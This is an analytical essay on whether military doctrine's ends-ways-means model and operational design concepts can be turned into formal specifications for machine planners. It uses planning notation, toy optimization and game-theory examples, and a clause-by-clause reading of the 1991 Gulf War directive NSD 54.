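# Ends, Ways and Means as a Specification for Machine Planners

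## The strategy model, the design concepts and what a planner needs

Western armed forces teach strategy as a relation between ends (what a government seeks), ways (how it intends to get there) and means (the resources it uses). Their staffs also use design concepts, such as the end state, the center of gravity and the line of effort, to turn a political aim into a campaign. Officers devised this vocabulary for other officers, who have years of shared schooling and can ask headquarters when a phrase is unclear.

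Machine planners are programs that search for or write plans to reach a stated goal. They range from the search programs of the early 1970s to today's language models. A machine planner works from a specification, which states goals, constraints and preferences precisely enough for a program to determine which plans satisfy it and which are better. If the military vocabulary could supply such a specification, a government that wanted a planner's help would already have its guidance partly written. Whether it can depends on how closely each doctrinal term matches something a program can process.

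### Lykke's three-legged stool

The three-part model is more recent than it appears. Arthur F. Lykke Jr., an artillery colonel, came to the US Army War College at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1976, after the Army had left him off its command list for colonels. The college prepares senior officers for strategic posts, and the head of its strategy department, Harry Ball, asked him to rethink how it taught the subject. In *Rethinking Strategy*, Webb (2019) used the college's archives, the record of a Senate hearing and an interview with Lykke to reconstruct what followed.

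Lykke also told the story himself in a War College podcast, *Lykke's Little Three-Legged Stool (Part I)*, by Lykke, Duckenfield and Whitt (2020). He spent about a year reading in the library and listening to lectures by visiting generals and admirals, and he noticed that they did not mean the same thing by strategy. Admirals called for a maritime strategy, which meant 600 ships. A few weeks later a Marine general wanted an amphibious strategy, and ships for that. Then one night Lykke dreamed of a three-legged stool labeled "military strategy," with legs labeled objectives, concepts and resources. An American eagle representing national security sat on top. In a second picture, part of the resources leg was missing, so the stool leaned and the eagle might fall off. He got up at two in the morning to sketch it. His father, a teacher, had always told him to use the simplest possible words, so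 he renamed the legs ends, ways and means.

Lykke's colleagues were slow to accept the model. When the head of the Army's Military History Institute objected that students should learn strategy in historical sequence, the commandant ruled for Lykke. Around 1981 two Army journals rejected Lykke's article setting out the model. By Lykke's account, the editors of *Parameters*, the War College's journal, doubted both the model and his expertise, while the editor of *Military Review* thought the subject wrong for readers concerned with tactics and operations. Webb attributes the model's eventual success more to Lykke's position than to his arguments. Lykke edited the college's strategy reader through the 1980s and included his own article in it. He stayed on as a civilian professor after retiring from the Army in 1984, while students and commandants came and went, and he had a short, well-rehearsed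 slide talk. He gave that talk to the Senate Armed Services Committee in January 1987. The witnesses from the other war colleges did not adopt his terms, but he came away regarded as an expert. In May 1989 *Military Review* published the article, with the model shown as a Greek temple on the cover. Webb is a critic of the model, but this chronology does not depend on his judgment of it.

The 1989 article, "Defining Military Strategy," puts the idea in one line:

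Strategy = Ends + Ways + Means

Ends are military objectives. In his Senate testimony Lykke defined an objective as a specific mission or task to which a force applies its efforts and resources, such as deterring war or defending US territory. Ways are "military strategic concepts," which he also described as courses of action, such as forward defense, collective security or the use of strategic reserves. Means are military resources: conventional, nuclear, reserve and allied forces, as well as manpower, materiel and money. Lykke confined the model to military strategy, which he considered one component of national strategy. He held that the same scheme would work for the other components, which were political, economic, technological and socio-psychological. He credited the model to General Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had supposedly described strategy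 in these terms on a visit to Carlisle in 1981. Webb found no trace of the visit in the college's files. The plus signs in the equation do not stand for arithmetic addition, since the three terms share no unit. Critics dispute whether the equation defines anything a strategist could solve.

Lykke represents risk through the stool rather than as a term in the equation. If the legs differ in length, the seat leans, and "the angle of tilt represents risk." *Risk Management Theatre Strategic and Operational Planning*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, quotes this line from Lykke. Suppose a government promises to defend a distant ally at its border but has divisions for only half the front. The resources leg is too short. The government can raise more divisions, switch to a concept that needs fewer of them, such as reinforcement after an attack, promise less, or accept the risk.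 The image helps an officer see where to look for trouble, but not how much tilt is too much or what unit to measure it in. The article finds no clear guidance for theater planners in Lykke's work beyond the metaphor.

The three words spread well beyond Carlisle. Cerami and Holcomb (2001), in *U.S. Army War College Guide to Strategy*, put balancing ends, ways and means at the core of the college's approach. *The Meaning of Strategy, Part II* (2018), an essay on the history of the concept, describes Lykke's definition as popular in military circles. The 2017 edition of Joint Publication 5-0 (JP 5-0), the planning manual of the US armed forces, explains planning as working out how (the ways) to use military capabilities (the means) to achieve objectives (the ends) while considering the risks. Neither that manual nor the other doctrine that Webb examined credits Lykke.

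*JDN 1-18* (2018), a joint doctrine note on strategy, treats ends, ways and means as tasks for the strategist, who analyzes the situation, defines the ends, develops the means, and designs ways to use the means to achieve the ends. On this reading, the ways are the unknown. The same is true for a machine planner, which is given the goal and the resources and searches for a plan.

### From national objectives to courses of action

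Ends, ways and means are much more general than an order to a division. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, joint planning gives the President and the Secretary of Defense options and advice at the strategic level, and at the operational level it translates national guidance into specific activities that achieve objectives and attain the military end state. Staffs make that translation using the concepts of operational design, the method by which they frame a problem and outline a campaign before detailed planning begins. Doctrine writers revise the definitions often. The current edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's official dictionary of terms dates from December 2025, and NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the alliance's counterpart to JP 5-0, replaced its predecessor in June 2026.

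The Gulf War of 1991 illustrates how the concepts fit together. The chain starts with national objectives, the aims that political leaders set. National Security Directive 54, which President George H. W. Bush signed on 15 January 1991, set four. In substance, they were to get Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, restore Kuwait's legitimate government, protect American citizens abroad, and promote security and stability in the Persian Gulf.

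A staff uses aims like these to derive an end state, the set of conditions that should hold when the commander's forces have reached their objectives. *Operational Design* (Reilly, 2012), a study from the US Air Force's staff college, distinguishes a national strategic end state from a military one. The distinction matters because the armed forces may finish their share of the work years before diplomats and aid officials finish theirs. Objectives sit below the end state and are the clear and attainable goals of the operation. An effect is the physical or behavioral state of a system that results from an action, and tasks are the actions that units carry out to produce effects. For example, the objective is to expel the Iraqi army from Kuwait, the desired effect is an army short of supplies, and the task is to cut the bridges on the roads south from Baghdad.

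A staff can always think of more tasks than it has units, so it uses two further concepts to choose among them. A center of gravity, a term that goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, is the source of power that gives a side its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. A decisive point is a place, event, factor or function that offers a marked advantage to the side that acts on it. A force often cannot strike the enemy's center of gravity directly and has to work through decisive points instead. Reilly, using examples from the Gulf War, connects Iraq's operational center of gravity with a decisive point in the Kari system, the network that linked Iraq's air defenses. He treats Israel as the decisive point for the center of gravity that the coalition had to protect. Israel took no part in the fighting, but Iraq fired missiles at it in the hope of provoking a reply that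 would drive Arab states out of the coalition and could break it up.

Planners use lines to put the work in order. A line of operation connects decisive points in space and time. Reilly's example of a physical line is the Southwest Pacific in the Second World War. A line of effort links tasks by purpose when geography doesn't determine their order. For instance, restoring Kuwait's government might require work on police, water, electricity and courts at the same time and in many places.

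The commander finally chooses among courses of action (COAs), which are candidate plans. Under joint doctrine, a COA must be adequate to the mission, feasible with the available resources, acceptable in cost and risk, distinguishable from the alternatives, and complete. The staff also lists the limits that higher headquarters has imposed and writes down the commander's intent. This short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state should guide subordinates when the plan fails.

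Reilly writes that no precise formulas exist for developing a design, and he warns readers against treating his method as a checklist. He argues just as firmly against theorists who distrust structure altogether, because a staff without any structure gets lost in the complexity of the situation and gives its commander nothing to decide on. But the structure he has in mind is a frame for discussion among people, and a program needs a good deal more than that.

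### What a machine planner takes as input

In classical planning, the simplest branch of the field, the world at any moment is a set of true facts, and anything outside the set is false. That set is a state. An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts that it adds or deletes. In symbols, action *a* can run in state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and it leads to the new state

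*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The planner receives an initial state, a list of actions and a goal condition, which is a formal statement that is true or false of any state. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal condition is true. Each action must be able to run in the state reached by the actions before it. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ states, so 30 facts allow about a billion. Much of the research in the field is about how to find a plan without visiting most of them.

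The standard notation is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 for a competition between planning programs. Six lines in its style are enough to send a unit to a bridge:

```
(:action move :parameters (?u - unit ?a ?b - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?u ?a) (road ?a ?b))
  :effect (and (not (at ?u ?a)) (at ?u ?b)))
(:objects alpha - unit base bridge - place)
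(:init (at alpha base) (road base bridge))
(:goal (at alpha bridge))
```

The first three lines define the only action. A unit can move from one place to another if it is at the first place and a road leads from there to the second. Afterwards, it is at the second place and no longer at the first. The remaining lines introduce a unit, Alpha, and two places, put Alpha at the base with a road to the bridge, and set the goal of having Alpha at the bridge. The planner finds that the goal condition is false in the initial state, that one action can run, and that the condition is true afterwards. It returns a one-step plan to move Alpha from the base to the bridge.

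A human reader assumes things the file does not state. The file has a road from the base to the bridge but none back, so Alpha can never return. The goal condition also does not require the bridge to be standing. If the list of actions included demolition, a plan in which Alpha reached the bridge and blew it up would satisfy the specification as well as any other, although whoever gave the order presumably wanted to cross it.

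Constraints and a cost or value function bring the specification closer to what the commander wants. A constraint rules plans out, for example every plan in which Alpha enters a certain village. A cost function ranks the remaining plans by what they consume, and a value function ranks them by how good their results are. Suppose the coast road takes 4 hours with a 20 percent chance of ambush, and a desert track takes 9 hours with a 2 percent chance. On time alone, the planner picks the coast road. If the commander counts one ambush as equal to *w* hours of delay, the routes have costs of 4 + 0.20*w* and 9 + 0.02*w*, and the track has the lower cost once *w* exceeds 5/0.18, or about 28 hours. The planner can weigh risk against time only because someone stated how many hours of delay an ambush is worth. A purely classical planner has no equivalent of Lykke's tilt. If Alpha is one liter short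 of the fuel that the move requires, the precondition fails and there is no plan.

The classical scheme also assumes that the initial state is correct, that each action has exactly the effects in its definition, and that nobody else acts. None of these assumptions holds in war. Reilly describes how George McClellan, the Union general, hesitated outside Washington in the winter of 1861–62 because his intelligence chief, Allan Pinkerton, estimated the opposing Confederate force at 115,000 men when it had fewer than 45,000. A planner with Pinkerton's figure in its initial state could have searched flawlessly and still chosen to wait, as McClellan did. Researchers have extended the scheme to handle uncertain outcomes and opponents, but these extensions require more computation and more probabilities that someone has to estimate.

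Language models accept prose, so a user can skip the notation and paste in the directive. But to check whether the resulting plan reaches the end state, someone still needs a condition that is true or false of the outcome.

### Doctrinal terms and formal counterparts

Some terms mean different things in military doctrine and in machine planning. An effect in PDDL follows from its action by definition, whereas in doctrine it is a result the staff hopes for, often in an enemy who is trying to prevent it. A doctrinal constraint is something higher headquarters requires a command to do, and a restraint is something it prohibits; a formal constraint can express either. Center of gravity is the hardest term to place, partly because, according to an article in Military Strategy Magazine, Western militaries have struggled to define it usefully.

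| Doctrinal term | Nearest formal counterpart | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| National objectives (ends) | Goal condition, or a value function if leaders would accept partial success | Doubtful: the guidance may not settle which |
| End state | Goal condition | Doubtful where a condition, such as stability, has no agreed test |
| Military objective | Subgoal | Close, if one can state it as true or false |
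| Effect | Fact that an action adds or deletes | Doubtful: the real result is uncertain and may depend on the enemy |
| Task | Action | Close |
| Means | Objects and quantities in the initial state | Close |
| Ways, as strategic concepts | Family of plans, or a restriction on which actions to use | Doubtful: "forward defense" fits many different plans |
| Course of action | Plan | Close, though a COA leaves more detail open |
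| Center of gravity | Fact or resource on which all of the opponent's plans depend | Doubtful: will to fight is not a discrete resource |
| Decisive point | Landmark, a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan | Doubtful: an advantage is not a necessity |
| Line of operation | Ordered path through places | Close |
| Line of effort | Partly ordered group of subgoals | Doubtful: the order survives, the shared purpose does not |
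| Constraints and restraints | Constraints on plans | Close, if the wording is exact |
| Risk | Probability of failure, or expected loss | Doubtful: Lykke's tilt has no unit |
| Commander's intent | Goal condition that stays in force when the planner has to plan again | Doubtful: the statement of purpose has no slot of its own |

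## Whether the formula defines a problem that can be solved

The terms of Lykke's equation lack a common unit and also differ in type: ends are conditions, ways are actions and means are quantities. A program written to add a condition, an action and a quantity would report a type error before it processed any of the values. M. L. Cavanaugh, a US Army strategist, made much the same complaint in *It's Time to End the Tyranny of Ends, Ways, and Means*, a 2017 essay for the Modern War Institute. He wrote that war's units of measure are as different as bombs and bandages, and that a set number of rifles does not convert into a sense of security. Sometimes more weapons make people feel less secure.

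Addition is also wrong because it lets more of one term make up for less of another, so a grand aim with no forces behind it could total as much as a modest aim with adequate forces. Lykke can't have meant that, because his stool tips when the legs differ in length.

One could read the plus sign as "and," so that a strategy is a list with three entries. That removes the type error, but good and hopeless strategies both have three entries. Elkus (2014), in *Beyond Strategy as a Means to an End*, compares the formula with Einstein's equation, which gives the energy content of an object, but nobody can calculate the "strategy content" of a strategy by adding up its ends, ways and means.

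### The formula as an optimization problem

A more charitable reading treats the formula as shorthand for constrained optimization, the search for the best choice within given limits. Some strategists write as if they had this in mind. For Hoffman (2020), in *The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy*, the strategist devises a concept that promises to attain the ends of policy within the means allotted and the existing constraints. Helmuth von Moltke, the 19th-century Prussian chief of staff, wanted strategy to aim at the highest goal attainable with the available means, in a passage that Milevski (2019), in *Western strategy's two logics*, quotes. Written out, the problem is to

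choose *w* from *W* to maximize *V*(*w*), subject to *c*ⱼ(*w*) ≤ *m*ⱼ for every resource *j*

Here *W* is the set of ways under consideration, and *V*(*w*) measures how well way *w* achieves the ends. The amount of resource *j* that *w* uses is *c*ⱼ(*w*), and *m*ⱼ is the amount available. If the ends are all-or-nothing and the outcome is uncertain, *V*(*w*) is the probability that the goal condition comes true. The equation now has a different form, in which the ways are the unknown. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine distinguishes theorists who equate strategy with the ways alone from others who take it to be the full set of relationships among ends, ways and means. In the optimization reading, the first group uses "strategy" to mean the solution, while the second uses it to mean the problem.

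As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a coalition wants to drive an army out of a neighboring country and has 10 divisions and 30 days of fuel. Its staff proposes three ways:

| Way | Divisions needed | Days of fuel needed | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal attack | 8 | 15 | 0.70 |
| Flanking move through the desert | 10 | 25 | 0.85 |
| Landing from the sea | 7 | 40 | 0.90 |

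The landing needs more fuel than the coalition has, so the best available choice is the flanking move. If the fuel supply falls to 20 days, only the frontal attack is possible, and the probability of success drops from 0.85 to 0.70. That drop of 0.15 measures the effect of the shortage, so Lykke's tilt, which had no unit, can be measured as a loss in the probability of success.

Even a properly stated problem of this kind can be hard to solve. Iain King, a former defense counsellor at the British embassy in Washington, points to one reason in another essay for the Modern War Institute. Budget planners usually expect each extra dollar to buy slightly less than the one before. Under that assumption, a planner can keep adding resources until the next one isn't worth its price. King argues that in war an extra unit may turn a defeat into a narrow victory, and so achieve more than the previous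 one. Suppose that one brigade gives a 0.05 chance of success, two give 0.10 and three give 0.60, and that a brigade is worth sending if it adds at least 0.15. A planner that considers one brigade at a time sends none, although three together add an average of 0.20 each. The problem still has a definite answer, but the planner has to compare whole packages to find it.

King thinks Lykke's formula works best in the annual budget round, which ends on a known date and rarely requires a response to enemy activity before the next round. Cavanaugh would also keep the formula for planning, to check whether the means can support the ends. His example is getting a tank to Timbuktu, which takes a calculable amount of fuel.

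### The missing causal theory

The coalition's choice depended on the last column of the table, and the formula gives a staff no method for filling that column in. *Ends+Ways+Means=(Bad) Strategy*, Jeffrey Meiser's article in the winter 2016–17 issue of *Parameters*, started the current argument with a similar objection. Meiser called the model a crutch. He accepted that it had once served to prevent a mismatch between ends and means, but he thought it was now "neutering the ways." Staffs ask whether they have enough troops for the job but not why the troops' actions should bring success.

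Meiser proposed defining strategy as a "theory of success," an idea he developed in *Bringing a Method to the Strategy Madness* (2024). He says a strategy should explain which actions will achieve which goals and why anyone should believe that they will. He also disagrees with Lykke about risk, which he thinks almost always comes from a mistaken belief that action X will cause result Y. He therefore wants strategists to write "theories of failure" in advance, describing how X might produce less of Y than they hope or something else altogether. One of his examples is the US withdrawal from Afghanistan. By his account, the Biden administration assumed that leaving quickly would keep American casualties low and would not immediately affect the country's stability. A theory of failure would have included a rapid collapse of the Afghan forces, and the administration could have decided beforehand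 whether to slow down, give those forces more support or leave even faster.

The flanking move in the table shows how much can depend on a causal belief. Suppose its 0.85 assumes that the desert is firm enough for tanks, and that on soft ground the probability is only 0.30. If the staff puts the chance of firm ground at 60 percent, the flanking move succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.63

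This is lower than the 0.70 of the frontal attack, so the choice changes although the ends, the list of ways and the means are the same. The flanking move is better only if the chance of firm ground exceeds about 73 percent. A planner needs this kind of information as a causal model, which gives the probability *p*(*o* | *w*) of each outcome *o* if the commander chooses way *w*. If the model represents the state of the ground separately from the final figure, someone can also check the ground, for example by sending out a patrol, whereas nobody can check a figure of 0.85 given on its own.

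Hoffman agrees that most writing on strategy omits the causal hypothesis. He cites the editors of *Successful Strategies*, a volume of historical cases, who suspect that mistaken theories of success cause more failures than overextension does. But he thinks Meiser overcorrects. A strategy that concentrates on ways is as faulty as one that concentrates on means, because somebody still has to find the resources. The optimization reading supports Hoffman, since a convincing causal theory of the landing from the sea would not give the coalition another 10 days of fuel.

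### The missing opponent

Milevski makes a different objection, that the formula does not account for the adversary. He finds two logics in Clausewitz's definition of war as an act of violence to impose our will on the enemy: an instrumental logic, in which force serves a purpose beyond itself, and an adversarial logic, in which an opponent with a will of its own resists. Strategy needs both. Someone who thinks only instrumentally may pick a plausible tool without knowing whether it will work against this enemy, and someone who thinks only adversarially is left with violence for its own sake. Milevski places ends, ways and means on the instrumental side. The model includes risk but does not tie it to what an adversary does. He quotes the strategist Antulio Echevarria, for whom the presence of an adversary distinguishes a strategy from a plan. King's example of a problem that Lykke's formula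 can handle is a humanitarian one with no adversary, in which an army hands out tents unopposed.

An illustration shows what difference the opponent makes. An attacker can choose way A, which exploits a gap in the enemy's line, or way B, an advance on a broad front. The invented probabilities of success are:

| | Enemy stays passive | Enemy adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Way A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Way B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

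A planner that treats the enemy as a fixed part of the environment uses only the first column and picks A. A worst-case planner compares the lowest figure in each row, 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B, and picks B. If the attacker believes that the enemy will adapt with probability *q*, whichever way the attacker chooses, A succeeds with probability 0.9 − 0.7*q* and B with probability 0.6 − 0.1*q*. A is therefore better when *q* is below 0.5, and B is better when it is above 0.5. The ends, ways and means are the same in every case, so the choice depends on an assumption about the enemy, for which the formula has no term.

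Worst-case choice also has a weakness, because it depends on which enemy responses the staff has listed. Suppose someone adds an extreme reprisal that would cut A to 0.10 and B to 0.05. The worst-case planner switches to A, even if the enemy would never consider it. To rule out the reprisal, the planner has to know what the enemy wants.

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, represents this by giving the opponent a value function too. Suppose the enemy counts certain defeat as a loss of 100, and the exposed troops and abandoned positions that result from adapting as a loss of 30. If the enemy can see which way the attacker has chosen, it adapts against A, because this cuts the attacker's chance of success by 0.7 and so reduces the enemy's expected loss from defeat by 70. It doesn't adapt against B, where the reduction would be only 10. A therefore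 succeeds with probability 0.2 and B with 0.6. The attacker should still choose B, but its chance of success is better than the worst case of 0.5. If adapting is instead a loss of 80, the enemy never adapts, and the attacker should choose A.

The order of moves also matters. If adapting costs 30 and each side has to choose without seeing the other's decision, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The enemy would adapt to A, the attacker would then prefer B, the enemy would stop adapting, and the attacker would prefer A again. In the only equilibrium, the attacker chooses A with probability 1/3, the enemy adapts with probability 1/2, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.55. The attacker does better by openly committing to B, which succeeds with probability 0.6. Milevski quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on this kind of commitment, a move that leads the other player to choose in one's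 favor.

With a causal model and an opponent, the problem becomes

choose *w* to maximize Σₒ *p*(*o* | *w*, *r*) *V*(*o*), where *r* is the enemy's best response to *w* under its own value function *U*

The resource limits still apply, and this version assumes that the enemy sees *w* before responding. Someone has to estimate *U*, usually from poor evidence about people who are trying to hide it.

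Elkus reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. A strategist can balance ends, ways and means catastrophically badly and still survive because the opponent has balanced them even worse. The quality of a strategy therefore can't depend only on one side's ends, ways and means. Milevski had made a related point in Military Strategy Magazine's *Whence Derives Predictability in Strategy*, arguing that ways determine the quality of a strategy relative to the adversary, while means set the physical limits of action.

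However, Milevski doesn't think game theory repairs the model, mainly because it deals with decisions and leaves out how well they are carried out. Folding in poker takes no skill to carry out, but an army can carry out a sound decision badly, and choosing a strategic concept is only the first step in a long process of acting and adapting. He is inconsistent on whether game theory covers the instrumental logic, saying early in the article that it does and later that it completely fails to. The earlier statement is better, since a player's payoffs represent its purposes in the game.

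His point about performance is a fair criticism of the small table above, in which each side decides once and the probabilities cover everything that happens later. A larger model can let both sides choose again after each new observation. The planner then needs a rule for every situation it might meet, and the number of situations grows quickly with the length of the campaign. King recommends adapting in practice, through repeated trials, using the results of each to improve the next. He says a process like this produced the combined-arms tactics that the Allies used successfully in 1918, but that it took four years and millions of people died in the process.

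### Questions instead of variables

Defenders of the model concede much of this. Whitt (2017), replying to Cavanaugh in War Room, the War College's online journal, grants that ends, ways and means leave out the adversary, the environment and adaptation to uncertainty, and that a strategy which ignores them will be deficient. But every model of war is wrong in some respect, and she thinks Cavanaugh asks this one to do too much. It does help people distinguish ends, ways and means. Strategists who confuse them may mistake means for ends, or list their goals and resources without relating the two, which is her criticism of recent US National Security Strategies. She also finds the old terms inside the definitions that critics prefer. The political scientist Barry Posen calls grand strategy a state's theory about how to produce security for itself, which contains both an end (security) and a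 way (how to produce it).

Whitt persuasively answers Cavanaugh's weakest charge, that American strategy has performed poorly since the military adopted the formula. Cavanaugh himself notes that correlation is not causation, and Whitt lists other possible influences, including domestic politics, civil-military relations and the difficulty of the task. She adds that the War College now speaks of the "alignment" of ends, ways and means, informed by risk, and no longer assigns Lykke's article.

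Although Elkus criticizes the formula, he also defends it by noting that Lykke presented the elements to his students as questions to ask, not as variables to plug in. The students were to ask what they wanted to achieve, how they could achieve it, and with what. On this view the type error disappears, because the elements are not meant to be added. Elkus blames the culture of the American defense community for the overly scientific use that came later. An article in Military Strategy Magazine sets a similarly modest standard, under which a strategy is sound if its three components could plausibly lead to success. In formal terms, this is a test that several candidates may pass, and it provides no way to choose between them.

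These replies work for officers, who can supply what the formula leaves out. Milevski notes that Lykke assumed a certain type of user, and quotes David Jablonsky, who wrote that War College students know from field experience that a scientific approach to human affairs has limits. A classical search program has only its specification. A language model can also draw on its training and may well mention the enemy unprompted, but the person who asked for the plan won't know which enemy it assumed unless someone writes the assumption down. The three questions are a sensible start to the interview in which a staff draws up a specification, but the staff still has to turn the answers into conditions, probabilities and limits.

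Some problems come closer to that form than others. Elkus, following the military educator Christopher Paparone, puts projecting force at the tractable end, since planners can model time and space mathematically and optimize. Holding a coalition together depends on negotiation among people who see the problem differently. At the other end are large, poorly understood problems that require "good enough" solutions and repeated rethinking of what the problem is.

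### When the means fall short

Suppose the coalition in the first table has only 12 days of fuel. None of its three ways is then feasible, and an optimizer reports that no solution exists. In Echevarria's caricature of formulaic strategy, which Elkus quotes, the strategist simply rebalances by scaling down the ends, increasing the means or introducing new ways. The formula doesn't specify how to choose among these. A program can work out that three more days of fuel would permit the frontal attack, or that the coalition could achieve a smaller aim with its current means, such as holding its present line. It can't choose between these options unless it is also given the government's preference.

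Revising the ends is also a decision for the government. Webb describes policy objectives as goals that rulers set in light of the country's interests, the power it has or can attain, and the costs it will accept. Ends therefore depend partly on means from the beginning, and the people who set them should hear when the means change. A specification can include a fallback order that states which aims to give up first and which changes the planner must refer back to the government. For the four aims of the 1991 directive, the order would settle whether a coalition that could not achieve them all should first give up stability in the Gulf or the return of Kuwait's government.

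Cavanaugh and King add that ends are not really final. American forces were still in Germany and Japan more than 70 years after the Second World War, and King argues that the lasting aim of the Iraq War was a satisfactory relationship with Iraq, and that defeating Saddam Hussein's army in 2003 was only a step towards it. A mathematical specification can accommodate this objection by requiring a condition to stay true over a period, or by counting value year by year, but somebody then has to decide how far ahead the planner should look.

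A planner also needs a rule for means that exceed what the ends require. Moltke's instruction to aim as high as the means allow has no stopping point, and he held that strategy serves policy but acts independently of it. Milevski objects that this separates the military objective from the political purpose of the war. Under Moltke's rule, a coalition with forces to spare in 1991 would have had a reason to keep fighting after Iraqi troops had left Kuwait. A planner whose goal condition covered only Kuwait would stop at that point, but it would continue toward Baghdad if it had a value function that rose with every Iraqi division destroyed.

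## Reading political guidance that is vague on purpose

Whether a planner in 1991 should have stopped at the Kuwaiti border or gone on depends on what the president's guidance required. The White House's three-page *National Security Directive 54* (1991) authorized military action against Iraq in twelve numbered paragraphs. It went to the vice president and nine other senior officials and stayed secret until 1997. An encoder, the person or program that turns such a text into a specification, first has to decide what kind of statement each clause is.

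### The 1991 directive clause by clause

Paragraph 2 of the directive lists four purposes. The first, "the immediate, complete and unconditional withdrawal of all Iraqi forces from Kuwait," comes closest to a goal condition. Observers can count the Iraqi soldiers left in Kuwait, and "complete" means zero. The other two adjectives are harder to encode, because "immediate" gives no date and "unconditional" concerns how the Iraqis leave. If Iraq had withdrawn in exchange for an island or a share of an oil field, a simple goal condition of no Iraqi soldiers in Kuwait would have been met, but the directive rules out such a bargain. The encoder therefore has to add a constraint on the whole course of events, for example that the coalition never makes a concession.

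The second purpose, restoring Kuwait's legitimate government, is also testable once someone has specified which government is meant. The third, protecting the lives of American citizens abroad, is a condition that has to hold throughout the war, and the text doesn't specify how many deaths would be acceptable. Read literally, it also covers the American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, so a program that counted every soldier's death as a violation would reject any plan to attack. Bush can't have meant that, because paragraph 4 deals with American and coalition casualties separately and requires only "every reasonable effort" to minimize them.

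The fourth purpose is "to promote the security and the stability of the Persian Gulf." It gives a direction but no threshold, since a government can promote stability a little or a lot. Five months earlier, the White House's *National Security Directive 45* (1990) used even looser wording. One of its four principles for the crisis was "a commitment to" the Gulf's security and stability, which a government can have without anything in the Gulf changing. The National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents, calls the two sets of objectives identical. For most human readers they are, but an encoder might write different conditions for them.

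The remaining paragraphs mix several types of statement:

| Paragraph | Substance | Type | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Withdrawal of Iraqi forces from Kuwait | Testable condition | The date, and what counts as a concession |
| 2b | Return of Kuwait's legitimate government | Testable condition | How much control it must have |
| 2c | Protection of American citizens abroad | Condition to maintain | How much loss is tolerable |
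| 2d | Security and stability of the Gulf | Direction without a threshold | Which changes count, and how much is enough |
| 2 | Use of conventional forces only | Constraint | Little |
| 3b | No Iraqi missile launches against neighbors | Testable, but forces only "should seek" it | What to do after the first launch |
| 3e | End of the Republican Guards "as an effective fighting force" | Condition without an agreed test | What makes a division effective |
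| 4 | Fewer casualties, less collateral damage | Preference | The rate of exchange with other aims |
| 7 | Israel stays out; force against Iraq if Iraq attacks Israel | Direction and conditional action | What counts as an imminent attack |
| 9 | No support for changing Iraq's boundaries | Constraint | Whether it covers what allies do |
| 10 | New leadership for Iraq if a trigger occurs | Conditional aim | Who decides that a trigger has occurred |
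| 12 | Operations end only when the president finds the purposes in paragraph 2 met | Stopping rule | The president's judgment |

The missile clause shows what can happen if the encoder chooses the wrong type. Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, and according to the National Security Archive the coalition had no confirmed kills of mobile Scuds by the end of the war. If the encoder had made "no launches" a strict condition, the first missile would have left the planner with no valid plan. A penalty for each launch fits the words "should seek to" better, and the planner would still favor plans that hunt for launchers after the first launch.

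Paragraph 12 refers only to the purposes in paragraph 2, so destroying the Republican Guards, Iraq's elite divisions, is a way of reaching those purposes and not a condition for ending the war. Operations end *only* when the president has determined that those purposes have been met. A program can report that the last Iraqi unit has crossed the border, but it can't make that determination for him.

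Even the layout can change the meaning. In the online transcription of the directive, items b to d of paragraph 2 appear below the opening line of paragraph 3. A program reading from top to bottom could conclude that paragraph 2 lists only one purpose, and that the war may end with Kuwait's government still in exile. The White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), dated three days after the directive, settles the matter by grouping the return of Kuwait's government and the protection of citizens with the withdrawal.

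### The clause about the oil fields

Paragraph 10 changes the goal during the war. It names three triggers: Iraq uses chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (*C*), is found supporting terrorist acts against the United States or its coalition partners (*T*), or destroys Kuwait's oil fields (*F*). If any of these happens, "it shall become an explicit objective of the United States to replace" Iraq's leadership (*L*). With *K* for the purposes in paragraph 2, the planner's goal is

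*K* if no trigger has occurred, and *K* ∧ *L* if *C* ∨ *T* ∨ *F*

A classical planner receives one goal at the start, so a second program must watch for the triggers and run the planner again when one occurs.

One did occur, at least on a natural reading. The coalition's ground attack began on 24 February 1991, and Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016) describes Kuwait's oil fields smoldering after the Iraqi retreat that month. On 27 February, with Kuwait City declared liberated and allied forces well inside Iraq, Bush and his advisers decided to halt the war, and a cease-fire took effect the next morning. The National Security Archive notes that the United States decided not to try to replace Saddam Hussein's regime, although Iraq had set fire to Kuwaiti wells.

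A literal program would have set *F* to true when the reports of fires came in. On 27 February its goal condition would still have been false, because Saddam was in power, so it would have searched for a plan to remove him. If its list of actions included an advance on Baghdad, it might have selected that.

This is only one of several programs that follow the directive literally. "Destroy" could mean setting the wells on fire, or damaging the fields so badly that they can't produce oil even after repairs. The National Security Archive paraphrases the trigger as an attempt to destroy the fields, which would clearly cover the fires, but the directive doesn't mention attempts. Paragraph 10 also doesn't require replacing the leadership by force, and paragraph 12 doesn't make a new leadership a condition for ending military operations. A second program, just as faithful to the text, could have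 accepted the cease-fire and pursued *L* through sanctions or support for Saddam's opponents. A third could have waited for engineers to assess the damage.

Bush may have thought the trigger had not been met, or he may have changed his mind. He was free to do either, since the directive was his own. An encoder who wants to preserve that freedom should have the trigger send the president a question instead of setting a new goal.

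One argument for the automatic version is that it makes the threat more credible. If paragraph 10 was the basis for a threat, its purpose was to keep the wells from burning, and once they burned the threat had failed. Carrying it out then had to be justified separately, given the lives and money it would take. A program that carries out the threat automatically removes this second decision, which is the kind of commitment Schelling had in mind. But this only works if the enemy knows about the program, and because the paragraph was top secret, someone would have to pass the warning on.

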